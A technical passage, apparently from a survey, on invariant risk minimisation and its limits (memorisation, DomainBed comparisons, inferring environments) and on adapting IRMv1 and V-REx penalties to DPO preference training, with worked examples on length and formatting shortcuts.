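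Their experiments on Colored MNIST support this. They trained networks by ERM and recorded the invariance penalty without training on it. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, then fell to zero as it memorised the data. At the end of training, however, changing the spurious feature could still alter the network's predictions on 60–70% of test images. The penalty vanished sooner with larger networks and smaller datasets.

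*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitting every training example can prevent a classifier from being robust, whichever penalty it is trained with. The paper studies linear classifiers with two environments and many more dimensions than examples. In some such settings, every learning rule that classifies all the training examples correctly by some minimum margin does no better than chance in the worst environment. In the same settings, a two-stage algorithm that doesn't fit every example can make the worst-case error as small as desired.

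This happens because, in so many dimensions, any useful classifier is nearly a weighted sum of the training examples. To put them all on the correct side of the boundary, it has to give enough weight to examples from the environment with the strong spurious signal, and so it picks up that signal. An invariant classifier that fits the training data exists, but no algorithm can distinguish it from the others that fit. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore rules out learning an invariant classifier here, although in ordinary prediction it often does no harm, which is one reason large networks work so well.

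Lin and colleagues designed *Bayesian IRM* to make the penalty harder to satisfy by memorisation. It replaces the single classifier that IRMv1 tests with probability distributions over classifiers, one estimated from all the data and one from each environment alone. For each environment, the penalty is the difference between how well the shared and environment-specific distributions predict that environment's data, averaged over the classifiers in each. If the features are invariant, the distributions nearly coincide and the penalty is close to zero. To reduce computation, the method approximates each environment's distribution with one gradient step from the shared one. It samples from both using the same random numbers, so much of the sampling noise cancels.

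The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST as the training set shrinks. The reference model is trained with ERM on data without the spurious colour.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
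| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The Bayesian version of IRMv1 barely changed accuracy with the full dataset, but more than doubled it with 5,000 images. Stronger weight decay and early stopping, which are ordinary protections against overfitting, helped much less. With 10,000 images, the two together raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to 50.7%, which is about the accuracy of guessing. The Bayesian version increased training time by 50% for a small network and 10% for a larger one.

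On a harder task, where each image combined a photograph with a spuriously correlated digit, Bayesian IRM reached 59.3%, which was better than IRMv1's 51.3% but still far below the reference model's 83.7%. The method is also Bayesian only in the final classifier, so the rest of the network can still memorise the training data.

Zhou and colleagues instead limit the features a model uses. They prove that if a linear model has more features than training examples, using all the features gives zero loss, so IRM can't identify the stable ones however the environments are arranged. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model that ignores the stable features can also reach zero loss.

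Their *Sparse IRM* gives each feature an on–off mask and caps the expected number that are on. The network learns the probability that each mask is on alongside its other parameters. If the cap is low enough, the network can't fit the data by combining thousands of weak accidental patterns, so it has to rely on features that predict well. The cap has to apply throughout training, because an unrestricted network may already have discarded the stable features by the time someone prunes it. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods. In their theory, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. However, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) describes its own finite-sample analysis of sparse IRM as the first correct one, which implies a flaw in the original proof.

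### DomainBed

While theorists studied small models, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether any of these methods beat ERM in practice. Their *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test bed of seven image datasets. The datasets include Colored MNIST, rotated digits, the camera-trap photographs from the first section, and several collections that mix photographs with sketches, paintings or clip art.

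For each dataset, DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, trains on the others, and tests on the one held out. It uses the same network architecture for every method, tries 20 random hyperparameter settings for each, and repeats the whole search three times. Equal tuning matters because researchers had often tuned their own methods more carefully than ERM. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, for example, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings that maximized IRM's worst accuracy across both the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily.

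DomainBed also requires each method to state how it chooses among the 20 settings, and compares three rules:

- Use held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time and use that.
- Use data from the test environment, but only for the final version of each model, so that nobody can stop training at a lucky moment.

With the first rule, ERM averaged about 67% over the seven datasets and IRM about a point less. No method beat ERM by more than about a point.

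None of the rules is neutral for an invariance method. The first can erase IRM's advantage, as the Colored MNIST results in the second section show. The third needs data that someone facing a new environment doesn't have. Leaving out an environment is closer to the real aim, but Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so this rule leaves one to train on and there are no differences between environments to penalize.

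### Why IRM rarely beats ERM

A tie on DomainBed could mean that the invariance principle is wrong, that IRMv1 is a poor version of it, or that the datasets don't contain the kind of shift it was designed for.

The datasets explain much of this result. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph in style, but the link between the dog's shape and the label is the same. Researchers call this *diversity shift*, as opposed to *correlation shift*, in which a feature's link to the label changes. Of DomainBed's seven datasets, only Colored MNIST reverses such a link by design. In most of the others, people could assign the labels from the object alone, and in such cases Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts no advantage for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that if annotation is nearly deterministic and works the same way everywhere, predicting the labels is already a causal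 problem and ERM should do well.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports simulations in which more data was enough to fix ERM, without any invariance penalty, when only the distribution of inputs changed between environments. ERM's error fell from 0.65 with 50 examples to 0.018 with 2,000. More data did not solve the problem when the spurious features were effects of the outcome. In that case, the error fell from 1.57 to about 0.8 and then stopped improving.

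The relaxation also contributes to these failures. In the two-feature example, full IRM finds the right predictor but IRMv1 doesn't. Bayesian IRM's gains on small datasets also suggest this, since they come from measuring the same kind of invariance differently. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and instead infers a probability distribution over which features are invariant. This keeps the invariance principle but requires a list of candidate features, which raw images and text don't provide.

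The invariance principle can also fail without the relaxation. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two different invariant predictors, each of which uses one feature. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ is a parameter of the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, full IRM selects the second predictor, which is worse wherever $\theta$ is positive. The harm here is small, since the loss is at most 0.50, but the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is not always the safest one.

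An exact constraint is also too strict for finite data. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise levels of three environments by at most 0.005, about as much as random sampling might, the only invariant predictor left for linear IRM was the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight tolerates such small differences, so in this respect it is better than the objective it approximates.

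However, they also prove that invariance across the training environments often extends to other environments. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of parameters that vary with the environment, then almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to find the representations that are invariant in all of them. The principle is therefore sound under assumptions about how environments vary, and it depends heavily on those assumptions.

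DomainBed's original comparison is now six years old, and its networks were small by current standards, but more recent results give little reason to expect a large general advantage over ERM. For example, even the better version of Yoshida and Slavakis's extrapolated penalty scored slightly below ERM on photographs and drawings. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses large pretrained models, covers both correlation and diversity shift, and repeats the finding of earlier comparisons that few methods beat ERM even with plenty of training data.

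Pretraining may change where an invariance method is most useful. Wang et al. apply theirs to already trained models as a final processing step, and report better worst-case accuracy on three real image and text datasets. Such a step leaves the large network unchanged and alters only how the prediction uses its features, so the network's capacity to memorise matters less. But it can't help if the pretrained features mix stable and spurious information in a way it can't separate.

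## Where the environments come from

Every method described so far assumes that the data is already divided into environments. This division matters at least as much as the penalty, because it determines which features count as spurious.

The pooled training data of Colored MNIST show how much depends on the way data are divided into environments. In 10,000 images with the usual noise levels, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images and its colour matches in 85%. The table shows two ways of dividing these images into halves, with proportions from an example in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022).

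| What matches the label | All images | Split A, first half | Split A, second half | Split B, first half | Split B, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |

Splits A and B divide the same images and labels into halves differently. In split A, the original, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both halves, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other, so IRM keeps shape. In split B, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both halves, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, so IRM keeps colour.

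### Recorded and constructed environments

The simplest environments come from labels recorded during data collection, such as the hospital, year, language or annotator pool. These labels take little extra work to use, and nobody can tune them to suit a model. But people record them for other reasons, so the spurious feature's correlation with the target may be the same in every hospital or year.

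Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the stable features if the spurious ones depend on the label in the same way in every environment. In their simulations, making the environments more different raised the share of stable features that a method found from 20% to 100%. They suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and comparing the highest value with the lowest. Their summary score is the median of these ranges, which could be close to zero if only a few features are spurious, so checking each range is safer.

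*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a different check, that some input feature must carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment. This is too strict as a general rule. In Colored MNIST, neither colour nor shape alone gives any information about which environment an image came from, yet IRM can use those environments.

Researchers can also construct environments by rewriting inputs. If they paraphrase every response in a dataset, the originals and paraphrases form two environments that should differ only in wording. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that rewrites that preserve the meaning or the correct ranking sometimes lowered the accuracy of strong reward models to well below chance. Training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult subset.

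In constructed environments, whoever designs the rewriting decides which features are irrelevant. Rewriting can also add a new spurious feature. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes an image question-answering dataset whose makers produced the losing responses by inserting invented details into good answers. Reward models learned to associate such details with bad responses instead of checking them against the image. Rewriting winners and losers in the same way should reduce this risk, because traces of the rewriting would no longer predict the winner.

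### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If there is no suitable label and no obvious rewriting, the remaining option is to infer the environments from the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced the best-known method, usually called EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ by ERM on the pooled data, then freeze it.
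2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model violate invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the resulting environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

The second step uses the IRMv1 penalty in reverse, keeping the model fixed and changing the environments to make the penalty as large as possible:

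$$\max_{q}\ \sum_e \Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|.$$

For two classes and the logistic loss, an example's derivative is negative if the reference model classifies it correctly and positive if it doesn't. The derivatives partly cancel in an environment that contains both kinds of example, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds all the correct predictions and the other holds all the mistakes.

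Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour. It misclassifies the images whose colour doesn't match the label, so splitting the images by whether it gets them right produces one environment where colour always matches the label and another where it never does. Shape matches the label on 75% of the images in both (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500). Colour's match rate differs much more between these environments than between the original ones, where it is 80% and 90%, and this makes the invariant learner stop using colour. Creager and colleagues report a test accuracy of 68.4% for EIIL followed by IRM, 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

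But if the reference model had learned shape, shape would match the label on every image in one environment and on none in the other, while colour would match on 85% in both. The final model would then drop shape and rely on colour. EIIL removes whatever the reference model relied on, so it helps only if that was the spurious feature.

Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise, which determines whether ERM learns colour or shape. With more than 20% noise, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with one hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

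A reference model that has memorised its training data is also useless, because it makes no mistakes from which to infer environments. Creager and colleagues had this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, where only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. They inferred environments more successfully with a partly trained reference model. Inferring environments this way and then applying worst-case training raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when the true combinations were known.

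Choosing when to stop training the reference model usually requires validation data with the labels that the method is supposed to do without. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports EIIL's worst-group accuracy with and without such data. Without such data, accuracy falls from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on a dataset of celebrity photos.

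Their own method, XRM, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each network's mistakes on the half it did not see, since a network can memorise the examples it trains on and so make no mistakes on them. During training it also changes labels to match the networks' confident mistakes, which makes both networks rely more on the easy feature. With these environments, worst-case training reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on four datasets, against 80.5% with human labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead starts from a fully trained network and finds the examples whose predictions flip when a fixed perturbation is applied to the input. These tend to be the memorised exceptions. Rebalancing the training data with them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Both methods fix the stopping problem, but still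 assume that the easily learned feature is the spurious one.

### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Lin and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two different worlds could have produced the 10,000 images. In the first, the environments are the two halves of split A, so shape is stable, while in the second they are the two halves of split B, so colour is stable. Pooling the environments gives the same "All images" column in both worlds.

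An algorithm that uses only the pooled data can't distinguish the two worlds, however many images it has, so it must treat them the same way and will be wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for essentially any pooled distribution of inputs and labels, another process produces the same distribution but has different stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original.

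They also built the second world as a dataset and measured test accuracy after the spurious relation reversed.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is stable (%) | Colour is stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL's success on the standard dataset therefore depends on shape being the right answer. XRM has the same limitation. Pezeshki and colleagues report that it reached 71% in the first world and 57% in the second, where ERM reached 85%.

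Extra information about each example can remove the ambiguity. Call it $Z$; it might be the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, their method finds the stable features if $Z$ meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is violated:

- Once the stable features are known, $Z$ gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data based on $Z$ changes that feature's relation to the label.

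The first condition rules out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out divisions that use the label, as EIIL's do. The method, ZIN, learns a division that depends only on $Z$, searching for the one in which classifiers fitted to each environment most outperform a shared classifier. At the same time, the model learns features that make this advantage small.

Their experiment with satellite data illustrates the first condition. The task was to identify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ERM reached 58.3%, while ZIN reached 66.1% when $Z$ was location and 62.5% when $Z$ was climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ZIN results to climate's direct connection with what grows in a place.

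Assumptions about the data can replace $Z$. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) divides the data by attributes of the input that are independent of the label, and proves that this works under certain conditions. The method could not divide the 10,000 images this way, because both attributes predict the label. For preference data, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can recover the non-spurious factors behind the text without measuring the spurious ones, given a model of how the text arises. Both results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the added assumptions exclude one of the two worlds.

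### Environments in preference data

In preference data the label is the annotator's choice, so an environment is a set of comparisons rather than a set of responses. Public datasets can often be divided into environments in several ways. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes prompts from two collections, covers several languages, compares answers from two different models to each prompt, and uses three to five annotators per pair.

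The model that wrote the responses is a promising choice of environment. Models differ in the length and formatting of their answers, and changing the model doesn't change what annotators value. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explicitly assumes that the relation between an answer's quality and its reward would stay the same if a different model had written the answers or a different person had judged them. However, if a strong model with a recognisable style is always compared with a weak one, its style will predict the winner in every comparison.

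Prompt source is a riskier basis for defining environments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows why a single source isn't enough, using a task where the model picks the odd one out among five foods. A reward model trained on lists of four fruits and one other food could learn "not a fruit" as its rule, and models trained this way often did no better than chance on other categories. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for shortcuts in each part of a preference benchmark and found that they differed. Apologetic refusals predicted which response was preferred among safety prompts, while markdown headers mattered among factual ones.

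But some of these differences are correct. An apology and a refusal may be the best answer to a dangerous request but a bad answer to a harmless one. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this with four responses in different styles for each item and prompts that call for each style. A penalty that forced style to have the same value for every prompt would make a reward model worse at this task. The reward should instead depend in a stable way on whether the style suits the prompt.

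Languages raise a different difficulty, because a reward model's scores can shift between them even when its rankings are correct. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored professional translations of the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Reward models generally ranked the pairs correctly, often more than 90–95% of the time, but gave higher scores in languages with less training data. One rejected response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. If all scores in a language shift by the same amount, the margins between responses in that language don't change, so a penalty on margins or on Bradley–Terry risks can't detect the shift. The shift still matters when developers apply one cut-off to all languages, or when a policy can get a higher reward by switching languages. Its size may depend on the reward model and the data, since *CroCo*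 (2026) found similar average scores across languages using another reward model and responses that language models had written in each language.

Some methods infer environments during preference training. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses soft clustering, and some reinforcement learning methods learn groups or pair prompts. Clusters inferred from comparisons alone have the same ambiguity as the coloured digits.

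### When annotators have different values

Annotator groups are the most natural environments in preference data and the easiest to misuse. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group of users might prefer a reply that affirms their faith, while another might prefer a secular reply. Mentioning faith then makes a reply more likely to be chosen in one group and less likely in the other, just as colour predicts opposite labels when its link to the label reverses. An invariance penalty would remove faith as a spurious feature, although both groups' preferences are real.

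This violates the first of Lin and colleagues' conditions, because an annotator's values are a direct cause of the choice. Annotator groups are valid environments only if they want the same things and differ in the prompts they write or the responses they see. One way to check is to give both groups the same comparisons. If they still choose differently, the difference comes from the annotators.

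Disagreement between annotators could still come from carelessness rather than different values, and most datasets have too few annotators per item to tell which. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes this point about hate-speech labels, where a two-to-one split among three annotators may mean that one has a different threshold for offence or that one misread the post. *HelpSteer3-Preference* averages the three scores that agree most, so its overall label hides much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' dataset is more useful for telling carelessness from different values because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

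Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries also found large differences in values within each country, so nationality is a crude way to form groups. These differences can't show up if the responses are too alike. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured security over self-expression. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with an answer that favoured traditional values from 15% to 60%.

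Ignoring the groups doesn't avoid the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the alternatives in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half the annotators value responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. If C makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, the pooled model ranks B highest. At 4%, it ranks A highest, although the annotators' values haven't changed. So when annotators disagree, even changing which model writes the responses can change the ranking a reward model learns.

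Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine which response has the highest average value across types of annotator. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If developers can identify the types, they can train a separate reward model for each and average the scores. This keeps the disagreement in the data but requires more training and memory.

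## Adding an invariance penalty to direct preference optimisation

DPO is a form of classification because it predicts which of two responses an annotator chose. Penalties developed for image classifiers therefore carry over with almost no change. No published method seems to use the IRMv1 gradient or the V-REx variance in DPO, so the two objectives below follow from the definitions and have no published experiments to support them. The nearest published method, CausalDPO, penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead.

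### From margins to a penalty

If $m$ is the DPO margin, the risk in environment $e$ is

$$R^e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

IRMv1 multiplies a model's output by a dummy number $w$ and measures how the risk changes near $w=1$. In DPO the output is the margin $m$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(t)$ is $-\sigma(-t)$, so the chain rule gives

$$g_e = \frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[-\log\sigma(wm)\big]\Big|_{w=1} = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[m\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

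The margin is positive for comparisons that the policy orders correctly and negative for those it misorders. Scaling up all margins would therefore lower the loss on the correctly ordered comparisons and raise it on the misordered ones. $g_e$ is zero when these two effects balance.

The margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-probability ratios, so multiplying it by $w$ is equivalent to changing $\beta$ to $w\beta$ with the policy fixed. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same $\beta$, and so the same reward scale, suits every environment.

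With $k$ environments and a penalty weight $\lambda$, the two objectives are

$$\text{IRMv1:}\quad \min_\theta\ \frac1k\sum_e\Big[R^e+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_e[m\,\sigma(-m)]\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\text{V-REx:}\quad \min_\theta\ \frac1k\sum_e R^e+\lambda\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1,\dots,R^k\big).$$

Both use only the margins that DPO already computes. The IRMv1 derivative has a closed form, so the software doesn't need to differentiate a derivative.

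### Accuracy against length

Suppose every comparison has a more accurate response and a longer response, which are sometimes the same one. The more accurate response wins 75% of comparisons in both training environments. The longer response wins 90% in environment A, 80% in environment B and 10% at deployment. These percentages are from Colored MNIST, with accuracy in place of shape and length in place of colour.

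A policy that looks only at length has a margin of $+t$ when the longer response won and $-t$ when it lost. The longer response wins 85% of the pooled comparisons, so the best $t$ is $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.735$. If $p_e$ is the share of comparisons that the longer response wins in environment $e$, then

$$g_e = t\,\big(\sigma(t)-p_e\big) = 1.735\,(0.85-p_e).$$

This is −0.087 in A and +0.087 in B, so its mean square is 0.0075. The best margin would be 2.20 in A and 1.39 in B. If $\beta$ was 0.1 and the policy is held fixed, the loss would be lowest at $\beta=0.127$ in A and $\beta=0.080$ in B. For accuracy, the best margin is $\log 3 = 1.10$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

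The table also includes the untrained reference model and a policy that minimises the pooled loss using both features, assuming that the features mispredict the winner independently.

| Policy | Loss in A | Loss in B | Mean loss | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Loss at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 1.72 |
| Accuracy only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
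| Both | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 1.38 |
| Reference model | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The accuracy-only policy has a lower objective than the length-only policy if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. This holds for both methods, because the two penalties are equal here. A policy with margins of $\pm t$ has risk $\log(1+e^{-t})+(1-p_e)t$, so its risks have variance $t^2\operatorname{Var}(p_e)$. At the pooled optimum, $\sigma(t)$ is the average of the $p_e$, so the mean of $g_e^2$ is also $t^2\operatorname{Var}(p_e)$.

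But ordinary DPO would find the policy that uses both features. Its loss and penalty are both lower than those of the length-only policy, because the accuracy information makes up for some of the mismatch in length. For the accuracy-only policy to have a lower penalised loss than this one, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 62 with IRMv1 or 44 with V-REx. Training could also settle on a policy that uses length a little, so $\lambda$ might have to be higher still in practice. At deployment, the policy that uses both features follows length whenever the features disagree, so it orders only 10% of comparisons correctly.

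The last row of the table is DPO's version of the constant predictor. A policy identical to the reference model has a margin of zero on every comparison, so neither method penalises it. DPO starts from this policy, so the timing of the penalty matters. When margins are small, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to ½ and the IRMv1 penalty is close to a quarter of the squared average margin, so any preference the policy learns, including one for accuracy, raises the penalty. With $\lambda=100$ from the first step, a policy that can use only accuracy would stop at a margin of about 0.02 instead of the correct 1.10. A practical run would therefore start with plain DPO and raise $\lambda$ later, as people do for images.

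The penalty also changes how much each comparison affects the update. DPO weights a comparison by $\sigma(-m)$, and the IRMv1 term multiplies this weight by

$$1+2\lambda\,g_e\,\big(1-m\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

For the length-only policy with $\lambda=19$, a comparison that the shorter response won counts about 5.2 times as much as usual in B. In A the multiplier is about −3.2, so the update pushes the policy towards the response the annotator rejected. Together, the updates from both environments reduce the length margin, as intended, but individual updates could be erratic.

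Small batches make this worse by inflating the penalty. The accuracy-only policy's true penalty is zero, but $m\,\sigma(-m)$ has a variance of 0.23 across its comparisons. With 32 comparisons from each environment, squaring the batch average would give this policy a penalty of about 0.007, nearly as large as the length-only policy's true penalty. Multiplying the averages from two independent batches removes this bias, as in ordinary IRMv1.

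### When the policy fits every comparison

Suppose the policy orders every comparison correctly with the same margin. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 and the IRMv1 penalty is 0.057. At a margin of 5 they are 0.007 and 0.001, and at a margin of 10 they are 0.00005 and 0.0000002. The V-REx penalty is zero at every margin because the risks are equal. The loss and the IRMv1 penalty therefore both approach zero as the margin grows, whether the margins come from accuracy, length or memorised comparisons.

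In DPO, the penalty can make the margins grow faster, because $m\,\sigma(-m)$ peaks at a margin of about 1.28 and beyond that point the policy can lower the penalty by increasing its margins further. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 means that the winner's probability relative to the loser's has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. The DPO gradient does little to counter this by then, since its coefficient tends to zero as the two responses separate, as *Online DPO* (2024) shows. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier work in which DPO did badly on nearly deterministic preferences and needed further regularisation.

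Some preference datasets are close to separable even without memorisation. A cheap way to make comparisons is to have a large model write every winner and a small model from the same family write every loser. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse what this does to features like bullet points or bold text. If the large model's responses have the feature with probability $p_c$ and the small model's with probability $p_r$, and the two write independently, then the feature alone identifies the winner with accuracy

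$$\frac12+\frac12\,\big|p_c-p_r\big|.$$

For example, a marker that appears in 70% of winners and 30% of losers gives 70% accuracy, however many comparisons there are. Several such features together can predict the winner much more accurately. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, excluding length, of answers to school maths problems. It scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

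Neither penalty would respond to formatting if the same two models wrote the responses in every environment.

The training results fit this account. Policies trained on a single pair of models had about 27% higher accuracy on their training comparisons than policies trained on responses from many models, but lower benchmark scores. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the multi-model dataset raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. An AI judge had ranked the multi-model responses, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. When Curci and colleagues used nine models without a judge, the average score was higher than the single-pair average for three of four policies, but still well below the score with the judged data.

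### When the prompt reveals the environment

In Colored MNIST, a model cannot tell from an image which training environment it came from, but in preference data the prompt often reveals the environment. If environment A contains programming questions and environment B contains requests for advice, the policy can treat length differently in each.

In the example above, such a policy could use a length margin of 2.20 in A and 1.39 in B. Each margin minimises the loss in its environment, so both derivatives are zero and IRMv1 imposes no penalty. The mean loss is 0.413, lower than the 0.423 of a policy with one length margin. IRMv1 would therefore favour a policy that relies entirely on length and adjusts to the topic. V-REx penalises this policy by 0.0077 because its risks differ between A and B.

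V-REx can fail in a similar way. Curci and colleagues point out that a formatting feature may predict winners in one domain and losers in another, and that a model that recognises the domain can exploit both relations. Suppose a marker appears in 70% of winners and 30% of losers for maths prompts, with the reverse for advice, so that it predicts nothing in the pooled data. A policy that favours the marker for maths and avoids it for advice has the same risk and the best scale in both domains, so both penalties are zero.

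It would help to use the same prompts in every environment and vary something else, such as the models that wrote the responses. This is only a partial solution, because a recognisable style could also reveal which model wrote a response.

### When annotators differ in care

Suppose two groups of annotators both want accurate answers, but one group reads carefully and picks the more accurate response 90% of the time. The other group reads quickly and picks it 60% of the time. Both groups pick the longer response 70% of the time.

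| Policy | Mean loss | Either penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.562 | 0.027 |
| Length only | 0.611 | 0 |

Without a penalty, accuracy is the better feature. With $\lambda$ above about 1.8, both methods select length instead. This threshold is far below the 19 needed in the earlier example, so a penalty strong enough to remove length in that example would remove accuracy in this one.

Wong and colleagues show that V-REx has the same weakness in supervised learning. IRM still works with extra noise in regression, because the noise leaves the average outcome unchanged. But comparisons have only two outcomes, and careless choices move the probability of each towards 50%. The best margin for accuracy is then 2.20 in one group and 0.41 in the other, and IRMv1 cannot distinguish this difference from one caused by a spurious feature.

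Giving each group its own $\beta$ would account for the difference in care. But it would also remove everything that IRMv1 measures, since a change in the strength of a spurious feature looks the same as a change in care. Developers would need other evidence of reliability, such as repeated judgements or test questions with known answers.

### How much DPO relies on spurious features

A penalty is worth these difficulties only if plain DPO does substantial harm. Moya and colleagues show that more data from the same distribution doesn't remove reliance on spurious features, but how much this matters depends on the task.

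Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added artificial patterns to training data and compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, and KTO, which learns from responses that people have separately marked as good or bad. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document contained an unnecessary date and incorrect answers did not. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem lay between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained 162 models in total, using each method with nine patterns, both percentages and three sizes of Llama model.

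Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, with accuracies of roughly 40–48% against 30–34% for DPO and KTO. DPO and KTO did better on maths, and raising the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% left their accuracy about the same or slightly higher. When the chosen response to every document question was "no answer", accuracy fell sharply at 90%. Accuracy was very low on two of the three instruction-following tasks at both 10% and 90%.

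DPO is therefore not always fragile. One possible reason for the maths result is that a stray word in the solution doesn't stop the model from calculating correctly. But every training set contained some affected examples, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy was lost when the first 10% of examples were affected. It also measured whether final answers were correct, and a policy could learn to insert dates without getting more answers wrong.

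### Averaging over known contexts

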